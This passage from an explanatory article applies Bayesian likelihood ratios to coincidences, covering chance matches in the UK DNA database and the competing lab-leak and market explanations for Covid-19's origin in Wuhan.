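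The people who run a database need to know something else, which is how many false matches to expect overall. According to Hansard's *Genetics* (2008), the Home Secretary told Parliament that different people with the same six-locus profile had come to light as the database grew, which was why Britain changed to a ten-locus test in 1999. Gill (2008), in *National DNA Databases and some other deliberations*, did the calculation for the new test. In 2004 the database held about 2.8 million people and 584,000 crime samples, which make 1.6 trillion comparisons. At a match probability of roughly one in a trillion, about 1.8 chance matches would be expected. The chance of at least one is 84%. (Gill's slides give 54%, which is actually the chance of at least two.)

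The pyramid calculation has much the same structure. A message about the speed of light has a likelihood ratio of 87,000 and very low prior odds, while a message of some kind has a ratio of 28 and higher prior odds. But somebody certainly left the DNA in Bolton, so ruling out other people made the remaining ones more likely. There may be no message in the pyramid at all, so ruling out 3,071 other messages does little to make the last one believable.

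### Covid-19 and the laboratory in Wuhan

The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses. The virus's closest known relatives come from bats in southern China and Laos, more than 1,000 km away. Some people think the virus escaped during research, and others think it spread naturally from animals, perhaps through the wildlife trade. *The Math of Suspicious Coincidences* suggests that the circumstantial evidence for a leak might be "enough to convict without even needing to look at any other evidence".

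To turn the location into a likelihood ratio, one divides the probability that a leak would have started an outbreak in Wuhan by the probability that a natural outbreak would have begun there. Both figures are open to argument. In this illustration, only the 0.8% comes from data:

| | Choices that favour a leak | Choices that favour a natural origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a leak would happen in Wuhan | 80%, because few other laboratories did so much of this research | 20%, because laboratories in many other cities handle coronaviruses |
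| Chance that a natural outbreak would start in Wuhan | 0.8%, the city's share of China's population | 4%, because it is a transport hub with markets selling live wild animals |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of a leak | 100 | 5 |

Someone who began with odds of 20 to 1 against a leak would end at 5 to 1 in favour if they used the first column, but at 4 to 1 against if they used the second. People also disagree about the prior odds. Most new human diseases have come from animals, but the original SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, after the epidemic was over.

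The selection enters through the first row. If the outbreak had begun in Beijing or Guangzhou, people would surely have pointed to laboratories there. This is the 1/K problem again, except that the cities are not equally good alternatives. Wuhan's institute was unusually prominent in bat coronavirus research before the pandemic, so it should get a larger share than a laboratory that happened to store a few samples. In that respect, the case resembles Newton and gravity more than the pyramid and light.

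The location is only one of the coincidences. Many of the earliest known patients had links to the Huanan seafood market, which sold live wild mammals. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues reported that even early patients with no known link to the market tended to live near it. Investigators also found traces of the virus in the part of the market where traders kept these animals, and some of those samples contained raccoon dog DNA. Supporters of a natural origin ask why a laboratory leak would first show up at one of the few places in the city where an animal virus could easily have reached people.

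Critics reply that doctors looked for cases around the market because they already suspected it, and that a crowded market could have spread a virus that an infected person brought in. No one has found an infected animal from the market, although traders had removed the live animals before anyone could test them.

Supporters of a leak also point to a 2018 funding application in which American researchers and the Wuhan institute proposed adding features called cleavage sites to bat coronaviruses. The Covid-19 virus has a cleavage site that its closest known relatives lack. The US defence research agency rejected the application, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead or that the institute had a virus close enough to be the ancestor. The application predates the pandemic, so nobody wrote it to fit the virus. But people searched it for resemblances after seeing the virus's genome, and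 similar sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses.

Anyone who calculates a ratio for the laboratory's location should therefore calculate one for the market too. Suppose an outbreak in Wuhan had a 50% chance of producing its first known cluster at such a market if the virus had a natural origin, and a 1% chance if it leaked from a laboratory. The ratio would be 50 in favour of a natural origin, which would outweigh a ratio of 5 in favour of a leak based on the laboratory's location, but not a ratio of 100. If the chance after a leak were 10%, perhaps because crowded markets spread viruses easily, the market's ratio would be only 5.

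In a 2024 public debate on the origin of COVID-19, with $100,000 at stake, both sides used Bayesian arguments and reached opposite conclusions. Both judges favoured a natural origin, but the dispute continued.

Official bodies disagreed too. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence. In March, German newspapers reported that the country's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%. The White House endorsed the lab-leak explanation on its website in April. In June, the World Health Organization's expert group concluded that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not rule out a leak. These bodies relied partly on the same evidence, so their conclusions are not independent.

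The WHO group said China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about the animals sold at markets, or information about the Wuhan laboratories' work and safety conditions. These records could show that an animal or a researcher was infected. Either finding would be much stronger evidence than the outbreak's location, and its strength would hardly depend on how many other cities might have looked suspicious.
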